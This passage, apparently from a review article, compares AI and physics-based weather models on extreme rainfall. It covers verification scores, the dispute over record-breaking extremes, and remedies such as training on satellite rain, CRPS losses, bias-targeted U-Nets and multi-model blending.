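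Loveday and Hertneky scored forecasts at single grid points and over equal areas of two sizes around each station, 21 by 27 km and 63 by 81 km. They treated the values in each area as an ensemble.

| Score | Single grid points | Equal areas |
|---|---|---|
| CRPS, all rain | HRRR ahead for the first 24 hours, then mixed | HRRR ahead at every lead time |
| twCRPS, above the 99th percentile | GraphCast ahead at every lead time | HRRR ahead at short lead times only |
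| twCRPS, above the 99.9th percentile | no significant HRRR lead | HRRR significantly ahead only at 6 hours, in the larger area |
| Discrimination above the 99th percentile | GraphCast ahead from 24 hours | HRRR ahead at 6 hours; GraphCast slightly ahead from 24 hours in the larger area, not significant |

The single-point result for extreme rain mostly reflects the double penalty on the HRRR's intense, narrow storms. Widening the area improved the HRRR's twCRPS more than GraphCast's, enough to reverse the ranking at short lead times. The comparison over equal areas is more relevant for a forecaster who looks at the map around a town and judges the chance of heavy rain.

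The HRRR's early advantage probably comes from its starting state. Loveday and Hertneky suggest that the radar data NOAA feeds into the model may improve its first forecasts of heavy rain. The advantage seems to shrink with lead time. For thresholds between 30 and 80 mm in the larger area, the HRRR was marginally better at 6 hours and slightly worse at 30. The time of day is unlikely to explain this change, because all the runs started at the same hour and the 6-hour and 30-hour forecasts therefore cover the same hours of the day.

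At the 99.9th percentile, the HRRR's only significant advantage is at six hours in the larger area. A fixed threshold of 50 mm gave similar results. The test therefore offers little evidence that a convection-allowing model is more accurate than GraphCast for the most extreme six-hour rain a day ahead, and it doesn't show that GraphCast is clearly better either.

The distribution of the HRRR's rain amounts at single points closely matched that of gauge readings, while GraphCast forecast heavy amounts far too rarely, partly because its grid is coarser. Someone who based warnings directly on the GraphCast map would miss many heavy-rain events.

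The discrimination score removes this bias. Loveday and Hertneky used the test data to fit an isotonic regression to the forecasts in each area, then measured how much the corrected forecasts improved on the twCRPS of the station's climatology. On this measure, GraphCast did as well as the HRRR or slightly better from 24 hours onwards. Its heavy-rain forecasts were too low but came at roughly the right times, so a user with a good record of past forecasts could correct them. Isotonic regression can't move a misplaced storm, so GraphCast's lead at single points is less informative than the comparison in the larger area, where the difference was not significant.

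The test compared only single runs. Over the United States, forecasters also use ensembles of convection-allowing models, which give probabilities of heavy rain directly and could do better than using an area around one HRRR run's forecast.

### The dispute over record-breaking weather

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, published by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues on 29 April 2026, is the best-known case for physics-based models. They tested ECMWF's high-resolution run, HRES, against GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi on weather more extreme than anything in ERA5 for the same place and calendar month between 1979 and 2017. By that definition, 2020 alone had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records over land.

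The AI models mostly had lower errors than HRES over all days, but HRES had lower errors on the record cases at nearly every lead time. The AI models forecast too few records and made them too mild, and their errors grew almost in proportion to how far the weather exceeded the old record. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the networks behave as if their forecasts were loosely limited by the most extreme value in their training data, a limit that physical equations don't have.

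Zhang and colleagues left rain out of their study because ERA5 rain has large regional biases and depends strongly on resolution. The headline of Tandon (2026), *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, an article for the climate news site Carbon Brief, refers to extreme weather in general. But the article also reports a comment by Kyle Hilburn, a scientist at Colorado State University, that the study doesn't address extreme rainfall. Citing the study as evidence about floods therefore extends its results to a variable it didn't test.

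The forecaster's dilemma also applies to the main comparison, because that comparison selects cases by what happened. Zhang and colleagues acknowledged this and added two checks. They first compared precision and recall, which account for false alarms, and HRES still did better. They then kept only cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a record, and HRES again had lower errors. The second check removes every case where only one model forecast a record, so it tests forecast intensity and provides little information about missed events.

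### How scores treat misses and false alarms

Zhang also co-authored the October 2026 study of evaluation methods by Biegert and colleagues. They tested HRES, GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and Aurora on 708 start times in 2022. All four models started from the same ECMWF analysis, and the researchers checked the forecasts against the same series of analyses. The table gives the results for heat records, with all lead times combined.

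| Model | Share of records missed | Share of forecast records that were false alarms | Frequency bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRES | 47% | 65% | 1.52 |
| GraphCast | 70% | 50% | 0.60 |
| Pangu-Weather | 82% | 50% | 0.37 |
| Aurora | 73% | 29% | 0.38 |

HRES missed fewer records than the AI models, but about two in three of its record forecasts were wrong. The AI models forecast records too rarely, which is consistent with smoothing. For wind, HRES forecast records at close to the right frequency, while the AI models missed more than 90% of the records.

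Common scores weigh misses and false alarms very differently. If the threshold is 50 mm, a forecast of 40 mm when 60 mm falls is a miss, and a forecast of 60 mm when 40 mm falls is a false alarm, though both are wrong by 20 mm.

| Score | Miss | False alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error | 400 | 400 |
| Squared error on extreme days only | 400 | not counted |
| Threshold-weighted squared error | 100 | 300 |
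| twCRPS of a single forecast | 10 | 10 |

Threshold-weighted squared error counts only the part of the squared error above the threshold. In a symmetrical case like this one, it penalizes false alarms three times as heavily as misses because it is designed for forecasts of the mean.

These differences explain the conflicting rankings. When Biegert and colleagues scored only record days, HRES was generally best, as Zhang and colleagues had found. With threshold-weighted squared error, HRES was worst at longer lead times, and false alarms made up 65–86% of its total error. With the threshold-weighted potential CRPS, which removes the effect of forecasting too many or too few extremes, HRES led at short lead times, but no model led consistently. The models separated record days from other days about equally well, except Pangu-Weather, which did somewhat worse.

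These scores don't suit every user equally, because the better model depends on what protection costs relative to the loss it prevents. Suppose someone takes protective measures whenever a model forecasts a heat record, and the measures prevent all the damage. At the frequencies in the table, for every 100 records that occur, a user of HRES would pay for protection 152 times and suffer 47 losses, while a user of Aurora would pay 38 times and suffer 73 losses. Following HRES is therefore cheaper if protection costs less than about 23% of the loss it prevents, and following Aurora is cheaper if it costs more. Messori and colleagues report a similar pattern from a study of temperature and wind, in which the IFS was more valuable where protection is cheap compared with the possible loss, and AIFS where protection is costly.

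The same trade-off probably applies to rain. In the West African downscaling study, a U-Net had fewer false alarms above 40 mm than ERA5's physics-based rain, but its rain amounts were too low. A flood service that can move pumps cheaply may prefer a model with more false alarms, while one that has to evacuate a town may not.

### The reply that includes rain

*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* addresses rain most directly. It compares 24-hour rain forecasts from HRES, GraphCast and FuXi for 702 start times in 2020, at lead times from one to ten days. For monthly rain records, GraphCast had the best threshold-weighted potential CRPS at every lead time, though its advantage over HRES shrank at longer lead times.

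This is evidence that GraphCast's forecasts contain information about extreme rain, but three features of the test limit it. First, the reference is ERA5, which GraphCast was trained on. The paper repeats part of its comparison against ECMWF's operational analyses, but an analysis describes a single moment, so it contains no 24-hour rain total. The correction can adjust for a consistent difference between HRES and ERA5, but not for days when ERA5 puts the rain in the wrong place.

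The second limit is the grid's 1.5-degree spacing. Near the equator, each box covers about 28,000 square kilometres, nearly the area of Belgium. A record for such a box is a very wet day over a whole region, and a cloudburst that floods one valley may barely change the box's value. The coarse grid also discards HRES's finer detail.

Finally, EasyUQ gives no probability to amounts above the largest in its fitting data, which in this test already include the new records. A weather service would have to fit the correction to past years. If the archive that defines the record includes those years, every corrected forecast would give a new record zero probability. Each model's twCRPS above the old record would then equal the margin by which the rain broke it, so all the models would score the same. GraphCast's good result means that record rain tended to fall on days when its forecasts were high,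 but not that it forecast record amounts or that this correction could be used to warn of them.

### Comparing ensembles with ensembles

Another way to settle the dispute is to compare ensembles, so that deep-learning and physics-based models issue the same kind of forecast. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) compares operational versions of GenCast and FGN with the ECMWF ensemble for record heat over land in 2022.

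Three days ahead, the Brier score, the squared error of a forecast probability, was 21% lower for GenCast, 24% lower for FGN and 14% lower for a statistically corrected ECMWF ensemble than for the raw ECMWF ensemble. Depending on lead time, 39–45% of the heat records were hotter than every member of the raw ensemble, compared with 9–17% for FGN. Statistical correction reduced the ECMWF share to 9–16%, so the raw ensemble's range missed such heat largely because of errors that post-processing can fix.

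Van Velthoven and colleagues tested four AI ensembles on heat, cold and wind in the same year, at lead times of two to ten days. One of them, U-Cast, uses a standard U-Net trained first on absolute error and then briefly on the fair CRPS. Measured against ERA5, U-Cast had a better twCRPS beyond the old record than the ECMWF ensemble for all three variables at every lead time. Two days ahead, it was 38% better for cold records and 16% better for wind. A U-Net can therefore outperform a physics-based ensemble on unprecedented weather, at least for these variables on a 1.5-degree grid.

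For heat records two days ahead, about 99% of FGN's improvement came from giving lower probability to records that did not happen. For cold records far beyond the old limit, the AI ensembles also did better on the records that did occur. Few cases are this extreme. For heat, only 28 combinations of place and time exceeded the old record by more than two standard deviations of the yearly extremes, and several may belong to the same heatwave.

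The choice of reference data can still change how the models rank. Wessel and colleagues counted 622,799 heat-record cases for 2022 in ERA5 and 795,818 in ECMWF's analyses, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When they used ERA5 as the reference, the ECMWF ensemble had a better Brier score than GenCast or FGN for records three days ahead. When they used readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models were ahead again, GenCast by 7% and FGN by 10%. Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that U-Cast generally lost its lead near the old heat record when they switched from ERA5 to ECMWF's analyses.

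These studies weaken the argument that neural networks can't forecast beyond their training data, but they don't show which ensemble is better for extreme rain. Networks forecast the broad patterns behind record heatwaves well, but record downpours depend on small storms. Wessel and colleagues write that it is still unclear whether AI models can forecast rain more extreme than any in the historical record, and that there may be too few events for a firm statistical test.

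Some evidence on rain comes from tests of generative models, mostly by their developers. The review by Messori and colleagues describes FuXi-Extreme, which uses diffusion to add fine detail to FuXi's forecasts. In global tests, FuXi-Extreme had a higher CSI for extreme rain than both FuXi and HRES. Another system refined FuXi's rain forecasts to a 1 km grid and beat HRES over China, but both systems underestimated the most intense rain. The review leaves out preprints and covers almost no tests of probabilistic models on record-breaking weather, which partly explains why it still favours physics-based models for such events.

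### Rain beyond the training record

A local rain record isn't necessarily outside the range of a global network's training data. ERA5, a common training dataset, covers the whole world, so a storm that is unprecedented in a desert may resemble many storms in the data from a wetter coast. The main example is the 2024 Dubai rainfall. According to Messori and colleagues, GraphCast and AIFS forecast it up to eight days ahead, although it was roughly twice the largest amount in the training data for the region. The researchers who studied the event attribute this to similar storms elsewhere in the training data, an effect they call translocation.

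The Dubai case shows that such forecasts are possible, but not how reliable they are. Researchers chose it because extreme rain fell there, so the forecaster's dilemma also applies to it. A full test would count the days when the same models forecast unprecedented rain over a desert that stayed dry. Translocation should help least in places that already have some of the heaviest rain on Earth, because the network has few stronger storms elsewhere to learn from.

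GraphCast's results were less favourable for the July 2021 storm in Henan, China, which broke the national record for hourly rain. It placed the rain better than HRES and, in forecasts started a few days ahead, followed the storm's development better. But it forecast too little rain in total, even when started at the onset of the storm, and HRES came closer. The cause could be a ceiling set by the training data or ordinary smoothing, and one storm isn't enough to tell which. If GraphCast's totals were too low by the same proportion for heavy storms well within its training range, smoothing would be the more likely cause.

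Removing extreme events from the training data gives a cleaner test. In one experiment, cited by Messori and colleagues, researchers trained the AI model FourCastNet without any strong tropical cyclones, and it then struggled to forecast Category 5 storms, the most intense class. The result supports the idea of a ceiling, but only for cyclones and only when the model has no similar storms from other regions to learn from.

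*Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) applies the same idea to rain with StormGen, a network that generates whole storms. Its developers withheld the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak intensity, including Hurricane Harvey, and generated 32 versions of each. StormGen received each storm's first rainfall and a label marking it as extreme. A forecaster wouldn't have that label in advance, so the experiment tests whether a network can produce storms that extreme, not whether it would forecast one on the right day.

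Physics-based models aren't limited by the rain amounts in past data, but their forecasts of unprecedented rain can still be inaccurate. Their convection schemes and grids limit how much rain they can produce, and if a model puts a storm in the wrong place, the people under the real storm get no warning. The HRRR, for example, forecast far too little rain for the 2021 flood at Waverly, Tennessee.

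## Reducing the errors and combining the forecasts

The developers of a neural forecaster can retrain it on better rain data, restrict the values it can produce, or change its loss function. A weather service that can't retrain the model can still correct its output or blend it with other forecasts. Each remedy addresses a particular cause of error and has its own drawbacks.

### Better rain data

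A network trained on ERA5 rain copies ERA5's drizzle and its weak downpours, so one remedy is to replace the rain in the training data. Schmitt and colleagues did this with Laxmi, a version of AIFS trained on IMERG satellite rain. They left out ERA5's convective rain, snowfall and runoff, which could have conflicted with the satellite rain, and kept ERA5 for the rest of the atmosphere.

Against IMERG, Laxmi gained most on heavy rain. The Brier skill score compares the squared error of a probability forecast with that of climatology:

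BSS = 1 − BS(forecast) / BS(climatology)

For rain above the 95th percentile one day ahead, Laxmi's score was 57% higher than that of the CRPS-trained AIFS ensemble and 54% higher than that of the IFS ensemble. A percentage gain in a skill score looks larger than the reduction in error that produces it. For example, if AIFS scored 0.20 and Laxmi 0.31, Laxmi's squared error would be only 14% lower.

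Laxmi also forecast heavy rain more often. It produced daily totals above 50 mm 68% as often as IMERG, while the AIFS ensemble and the IFS each produced them about 30% as often. Above 100 mm, the figure was 38% for Laxmi, 17% for the IFS and 4% for the AIFS trained on squared error. These figures are ratios of frequencies, so 100 mm in the wrong place counts as much as 100 mm in the right one, although the paper describes them as shares of observed events that the models captured. Laxmi produced no totals above 300 mm, and the IFS produced them about a tenth as often as IMERG.

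The IFS also remained useful for forecasting storms. Schmitt and colleagues forecast the total rain from ten tropical systems that made landfall in India, starting at least three days ahead. For totals above 150 mm, Laxmi had the best Brier score in seven storms, the IFS in two and the AIFS ensemble in one. Above 250 mm, Laxmi and the IFS were each best in five.

Part of Laxmi's advantage comes from scoring it on the dataset it was trained on, while AIFS and the IFS had no statistical correction. The gauge test in Ecuador, where an IMERG-trained AIFS also did best, suggests that some of the advantage is real. Laxmi's CRPS advantage over the AIFS ensemble shrinks from 19% at one day to 3% at ten days. This would be expected if better rain data mainly improve how a model derives rain from the forecast weather, because by day 10 errors in the forecast winds and moisture matter more, and Laxmi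 learned to forecast winds and moisture from ERA5, as AIFS did.

Training Laxmi took about ten days on 128 graphics processors. IMERG starts in June 2000, so Laxmi had about 23 years of rain data for training, roughly half the span of the ERA5 data (1979–2022) used to train AIFS Single. Laxmi was also trained on ERA5 starting states, so a weather service would have to train it further on its own live analysis before using it.

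NeuralGCM keeps a physics-based core, which solves the equations for large-scale motion, and uses neural networks in place of the schemes for smaller processes. The core is differentiable, so the training program can calculate how a change in the networks affects the rain several steps later. In *Neural general circulation models optimized to predict satellite-based precipitation observations*, Yuval, Langmore and colleagues (2024) trained a version directly on satellite rain. They report a more realistic distribution of amounts, better extremes and a better daily cycle than ERA5 or a global model with a grid fine enough to simulate storms. Its medium-range rain forecasts were also better than the ECMWF ensemble's.

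Their grid is 2.8 degrees, so each box covers about the area of Austria, and a good score for extremes at that scale is little evidence of skill at forecasting flash floods. When Schmitt and colleagues averaged Laxmi's forecasts onto the same grid, Laxmi's errors were more than 10% lower, with the largest gap at the shortest lead times. A finer hybrid is hard to train because satellite rain data don't always agree with ERA5's humidity and rising air. A model with a physics core has to reconcile them, whereas Laxmi can forecast rain that its own moisture forecast doesn't support.

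### Ruling out impossible values

Many developers set negative rain to zero only after the forecast has finished. In AIFS Single, a bounding layer does this during training as well, and Moldovan and colleagues show why that matters. With squared error, the gradient for a forecast of f mm when y mm fell is 2(f − y), and training raises the forecast when the gradient is negative. The gradient is −0.4 both for an output of −0.2 mm on a dry day and for an output of 0.25 mm on a day with 0.45 mm of rain. Without the bounding layer, training therefore treats a dry forecast slightly below zero the same way as a drizzle forecast that is too low.

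Observed rain is never negative, so its average near the dry boundary, μ, is slightly above zero. The training corrections balance only when the forecast f equals μ, so forecasts for dry places drift towards faint drizzle. With the bounding layer, a raw output of −0.2 mm becomes zero, which matches the dry day, so no correction is needed. The network can then produce raw values well below zero for dry regions. When the researchers removed the layer from a finished forecast, the Sahara had strongly negative values.

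In one five-day forecast, the network with the bounding layer predicted dry conditions at about 30% of grid points, compared with 10% for the same network trained without the layer. It predicted light rain of up to 0.5 mm in six hours at about 40% of points, compared with 60% without the layer. The version without the layer scored about the same on SEEPS as the old AIFS, even though it had the new version's extra training data, so the gain of roughly one day of lead time on that score came mainly from the bounding.

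The method takes almost no computing power to run, but it doesn't address uncertainty. If a place has a 10% chance of 1 mm of rain and otherwise stays dry, the forecast that minimizes squared error is still 0.1 mm. The method also doesn't restore the peaks. Over Europe in 2023, AIFS Single distinguished days with 1 to 10 mm from other days better than the IFS did, but it still forecast amounts above 10 mm too rarely and did worse than the IFS at those amounts.

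A similar layer keeps related amounts consistent. The old AIFS sometimes forecast more convective rain than total rain. The new one forecasts the convective share as a number between 0 and 1 and multiplies it by the total.

No such limit would have caught the false rain that AIFS Single 1.0 forecast at fixed points, because 2 mm a day is a possible amount. The network had learned a false link between wet soil and rain. According to ECMWF (2026), whose staff nicknamed the fault "rain pox", it began when a new IFS cycle changed the soil moisture in the starting state. Where real rain fell, the network seemed to add the false rain to it.

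ECMWF made an emergency fix to the IFS soil moisture on 14 May 2025 and put the retrained network, version 1.1, into service on 31 July. ECMWF describes its overall skill as equivalent to the previous version's. The fault shows why a service should rerun its rain checks whenever the model that supplies the starting state changes, even if the network stays the same.

### Training for the whole distribution

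Squared error favours a single middling forecast. A loss based on CRPS scores several forecasts together, and it rewards them for differing when the outcome is uncertain. Take the earlier example of a 30% chance of 40 mm on an otherwise dry day, and score each kind of ensemble with the fair version of CRPS:

| Ensemble | Expected CRPS (mm) |
|---|---|
| every member forecasts 12 mm | 16.8 |
| every member forecasts no rain | 12.0 |
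| each member has a 30% chance of forecasting 40 mm | 8.4 |

An ensemble scores best when the right share of its members forecast 40 mm. Some members therefore still forecast heavy rain, but averaging them into the ensemble mean smooths it out.

Training with the CRPS takes several times longer than with squared error, because the network has to make several forecasts for each case (four for Laxmi). The forecast rain can also be only as heavy as the rain in the training data. The CRPS-trained AIFS forecast totals above 50 mm about 30% as often as they occurred in IMERG. When Schmitt and colleagues changed the rain data but kept the loss, that figure rose to 68%. The CRPS also doesn't guarantee enough spread. The ideal spread-skill ratio is 1, but one day ahead the ratio against IMERG was 0.50 for the AIFS ensemble, 0.66 for the IFS and 0.83 for Laxmi.

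The basic form of CRPS scores each grid cell separately, so a network could predict the right probabilities in every cell and still produce maps with unrealistic patterns of wet cells. Generative adversarial training addresses the pattern directly, because the critic scores whole maps. In the West African downscaling study, adding a critic increased the predicted heavy rain from too little to about the right amount.

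A critic can also lower the amount of heavy rain forecast, because a map with far too much looks unlike any observed map. Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Improving the fine structure of intense rainfall forecast*, trained the same U-Net-like network with and without a critic. It used rain forecasts from ECMWF and two Chinese regional models, with grids of 9 and 3 km, to forecast three-hour totals over North China up to 24 hours ahead. Both versions used a loss that gives exponentially more weight to heavier rain. In summer 2024, the version without a critic forecast more than 40 mm in three hours 2.5 times as often as it occurred. The version with the critic forecast it 0.91 times as often as it occurred.

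The version with the critic had a CSI of 0.10 at 40 mm, 46% higher than the 3 km model's, and an FSS of 0.35, 38% higher. But when heavy rain fell in scattered storms rather than organised bands, the 3 km model did slightly better at 40 mm. Training is delicate because the generator and critic have to improve at a similar pace, so the researchers updated the generator only once every nine steps to keep training stable. Such networks can also produce too little variety, and they have few examples of rare storms to learn from. Fang and colleagues suggest diffusion, the method behind GenCast, as a more stable alternative that produces probabilities naturally.

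This network makes one map, not an ensemble. The map's realistic detail can still be in the wrong place, and nothing in the map indicates when it is.

Changing only the loss takes less computation and keeps a single forecast. Cao and Li use a loss based on probability matching, which compares forecast and observed amounts by rank. They report less smoothing in short-range forecasts and a rain frequency that matches observations. The focal loss in GENESIS had a similar purpose. With either loss, a forecast can have the right number of heavy-rain cells but put them in the wrong places.

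### Correcting a physics-based forecast

A service can also train a U-Net on a physics-based model's past errors, without changing the model. Tang, Shen and colleagues, in *Bias-targeted deep learning enhances short-range heavy rainfall forecasts*, did this for ECMWF forecasts over the Yangtze delta in eastern China. Their U-Net has 39 input maps of ECMWF's rain, humidity, winds and other fields, plus terrain. They trained it on days from 2019 to 2024 and tested it on January to October 2025.

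The network predicts the error in ECMWF's rain forecast instead of the rain itself. According to OneScience's *UnetDif*, an independent reproduction, a single U-Net has four outputs, one each for dry areas, false alarms, overestimates and underestimates. Errors of opposite sign therefore don't share an output, where they could average out. The table shows daily totals at a lead time of 36 hours. Recall is calculated from the frequency bias and the false-alarm share.

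| | CSI, 10 mm | Frequency bias, 10 mm | CSI, 50 mm | Frequency bias, 50 mm | Recall, 50 mm | False-alarm share, 50 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.427 | 1.08 | 0.194 | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.61 |
| Quantile mapping | 0.399 | 0.94 | 0.195 | 0.99 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Ordinary U-Net | 0.454 | 1.04 | 0.131 | 0.26 | 0.15 | 0.44 |
| Bias-targeted U-Net | 0.445 | 1.46 | 0.237 | 1.23 | 0.43 | 0.65 |

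The ordinary U-Net was best at 10 mm and worst at 50 mm, where it forecast heavy rain only a quarter as often as it fell. Judging it only on moderate rain would have led forecasters to adopt a correction that removed most of the flood warnings. The bias-targeted network caught 43% of the heavy rain, against 28% for ECMWF, with a slightly larger share of false alarms, but it forecast amounts above 10 mm nearly 50% too often.

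Quantile mapping raised ECMWF's frequency of heavy rain to the right level, but the CSI stayed the same because the extra heavy rain was mostly in the wrong place. The U-Net did raise the CSI, so it probably used the humidity and wind maps to identify where ECMWF's rain was too light.

The gain varied from storm to storm. Among the 20 forecasts with the most heavy rain, the bias-targeted network did better than ECMWF in 15 and worse in five. Several of these forecasts came from runs 12 hours apart and covered the same spell of rain, so the sample contains fewer than 20 independent storms.

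### Blending several models

Averaging several forecasts is the simplest way to combine them and cancels some errors, but it lowers the peaks, as the Ghana hybrid showed. If three models each put a 45 mm storm in a different place, their average is 15 mm over three times the area. In North China, Fang and colleagues tested an average that gives more weight to models that agree with each other. It did well for rainfall up to 20 mm in three hours and poorly at 40 mm.

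In *Enhancing the Forecasting Capability of Multi-Model Blending Algorithms for Extreme Precipitation*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) describe a blending system from China's National Meteorological Center. It uses a two-stage U-Net, rather than averaging, to combine 24-hour rain forecasts from six physics-based models.

1. For each grid cell, the U-Net gives a probability to each of six classes of rain, from dry to 100 mm or more.
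2. The system turns the probabilities into an amount by multiplying each by a typical value for its class and adding the results. The top class counts as 200 mm.

The second stage still produces an average, which can't exceed 200 mm. In cells where the U-Net forecasts the top class, the system therefore ranks the blended amounts and replaces each with the ECMWF amount of the same rank, with a minimum of 100 mm. This keeps the blend's placement of the extreme rain but uses ECMWF's amounts.

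Wang and colleagues trained the U-Net with a Dice loss, which measures the overlap between forecast and observed areas. For yes-or-no forecasts, the overlap equals 2 · CSI / (1 + CSI), so the network in effect trains on CSI, the score the paper reports. They also added readings from 2,411 weather stations to the gridded rain data, because the gridded data smooths the peaks. The scores below are for April to September 2025 at the same stations.

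| | CSI, 50 mm | Frequency bias, 50 mm | CSI, 100 mm | Frequency bias, 100 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECMWF | 0.152 | 0.41 | 0.042 | 0.12 |
| GFS | 0.170 | 0.51 | 0.057 | 0.27 |
| Best regional model (CMA-GD) | 0.177 | 1.48 | 0.059 | 1.16 |
| Existing blend | 0.223 | 0.95 | 0.107 | 1.22 |
| U-Net, gridded rain only | 0.222 | 0.73 | 0.094 | 0.61 |
| U-Net, gridded rain and stations | 0.245 | 0.99 | 0.101 | 0.87 |

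The new system's CSI at 50 mm is 61% higher than ECMWF's but only 10% higher than that of the service's existing blend, which combines the models point by point. At 100 mm the existing blend scored slightly better. A service that already blends its forecasts should therefore expect a modest gain. The station data clearly helped, raising the frequency bias at 50 mm from 0.73 to 0.99.

The blend can also move a band of rain. For 26 June 2025, ECMWF forecast a band of heavy rain in South China 1 to 2 degrees of latitude too far north. The CSI at 50 mm was 0.05 for ECMWF and 0.48 for the blend. Wang and colleagues think the U-Net learned how the models tend to misplace rain in such conditions. A simpler explanation is that one of the other five models had the band further south. The researchers also picked this case themselves.

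### Raising the CSI by forecasting too much rain

A higher CSI can come from better forecasts or just from warning over a larger area. Write the score as H/U, where H is the number of hits and U the sum of hits, misses and false alarms. Suppose a model adds one cell to its warning area, and the cell has a chance s of heavy rain. If heavy rain falls, a miss becomes a hit, so H rises by one and U stays the same. If it doesn't, U rises by one. On average the score improves whenever

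s > CSI / (1 + CSI)

At a CSI of 0.194, ECMWF's score at 50 mm over the Yangtze delta, an extra warning raises the score if its chance of being right is above about one in six, so even warnings that are wrong four times out of five can help. For example, if heavy rain falls in 100 cells and a model warns in 70 cells, 28 of them correctly, its CSI is 0.20. Warning in another 100 cells that each have a 20% chance of heavy rain raises the CSI to 0.22, but false alarms rise from 42 to 122.

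The equitable threat score corrects for chance hits, but these are few for rare events, so it offers little protection. For the Yangtze delta, the scores at 50 mm were 0.189 for ECMWF and 0.230 for the bias-targeted network, close to their CSI values.

Real forecasts show both good and bad trades:

- For a Yangtze delta forecast started on 7 June 2025, the bias-targeted U-Net had a CSI of 0.29 against ECMWF's 0.10. It forecast heavy rain over 2.2 times the observed area and caught about 72% of it, but about two thirds of its warnings were false alarms.
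- In a North China case from July 2025, adding station data to the Chinese blend raised the CSI from 0.31 to 0.44 and the frequency bias from 0.95 to 1.73. By calculation from those scores, about half the extra warnings were right, twice the share needed to raise the CSI.

The extra warnings in the North China case may well be worthwhile. A service can check any correction the same way by dividing the extra hits by the extra warnings and asking whether its users would act on a chance that low. It can also compare two systems at the same frequency bias by adjusting each one's warning threshold.

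### When there is nothing to correct

Statistical correction can correct the rain amounts in a forecast, but it can't add information about which days will be wet. If heavy rain follows forecasts of 5 mm as often as forecasts of 50 mm, the best correction gives every day the climatological chance of heavy rain. A U-Net can do better only if its other inputs contain information that the rain forecast lacks.

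The Chinese blend's results differ by weather type. The table gives its CSI for 24-hour rainfall of 100 mm or more, alongside the best score among ECMWF, GFS and CMA-GD.

| Weather system | Best single model | U-Net blend |
|---|---|---|
| Tropical cyclone | 0.157 | 0.199 |
| Extratropical cyclone | 0.071 | 0.113 |
| Subtropical high | 0.061 | 0.112 |
| Low-level wind shear | 0.054 | 0.089 |
| Trough | 0.017 | 0.040 |
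| Low-level jet | 0.011 | 0.016 |

For typhoons, the single models already put much of the extreme rain in roughly the right place, and the blend improved on the best of them, GFS, by 26.8%. For troughs, which are elongated areas of low pressure, the blend more than doubled the score, but only to 0.04. For low-level jets, which are narrow bands of fast wind a kilometre or so above the ground, it scored only 0.016. If the frequency bias were 1, the blend would catch about 3% of the extreme rain from low-level jets, compared with a third for typhoons. These scores come from one season with few typhoons.

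Fang and colleagues found the same limit in North China. When none of the three input models predicted the rain, their network didn't either. In July 2024 all three predicted that a long band of rain would form at about 15 hours, at least six hours too early, and so did the network.

Adding recent observations can improve a model's rain forecast, at least at short lead times. Chen (2026), in *Bridging Global AI Models and Local Extremes*, gave a correction network both GraphCast's forecast and recent rain analyses for southern China. Six hours ahead, the network's CSI for rain of at least 10 mm was twice that of GraphCast alone. Up to about 12 hours ahead, the network relied mainly on extending the recent rain pattern, so much of the gain came from nowcasting rather than from correcting GraphCast. At longer lead times it relied on GraphCast's large-scale winds and moisture, so any error in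 the global forecast carries over to the rain forecast.
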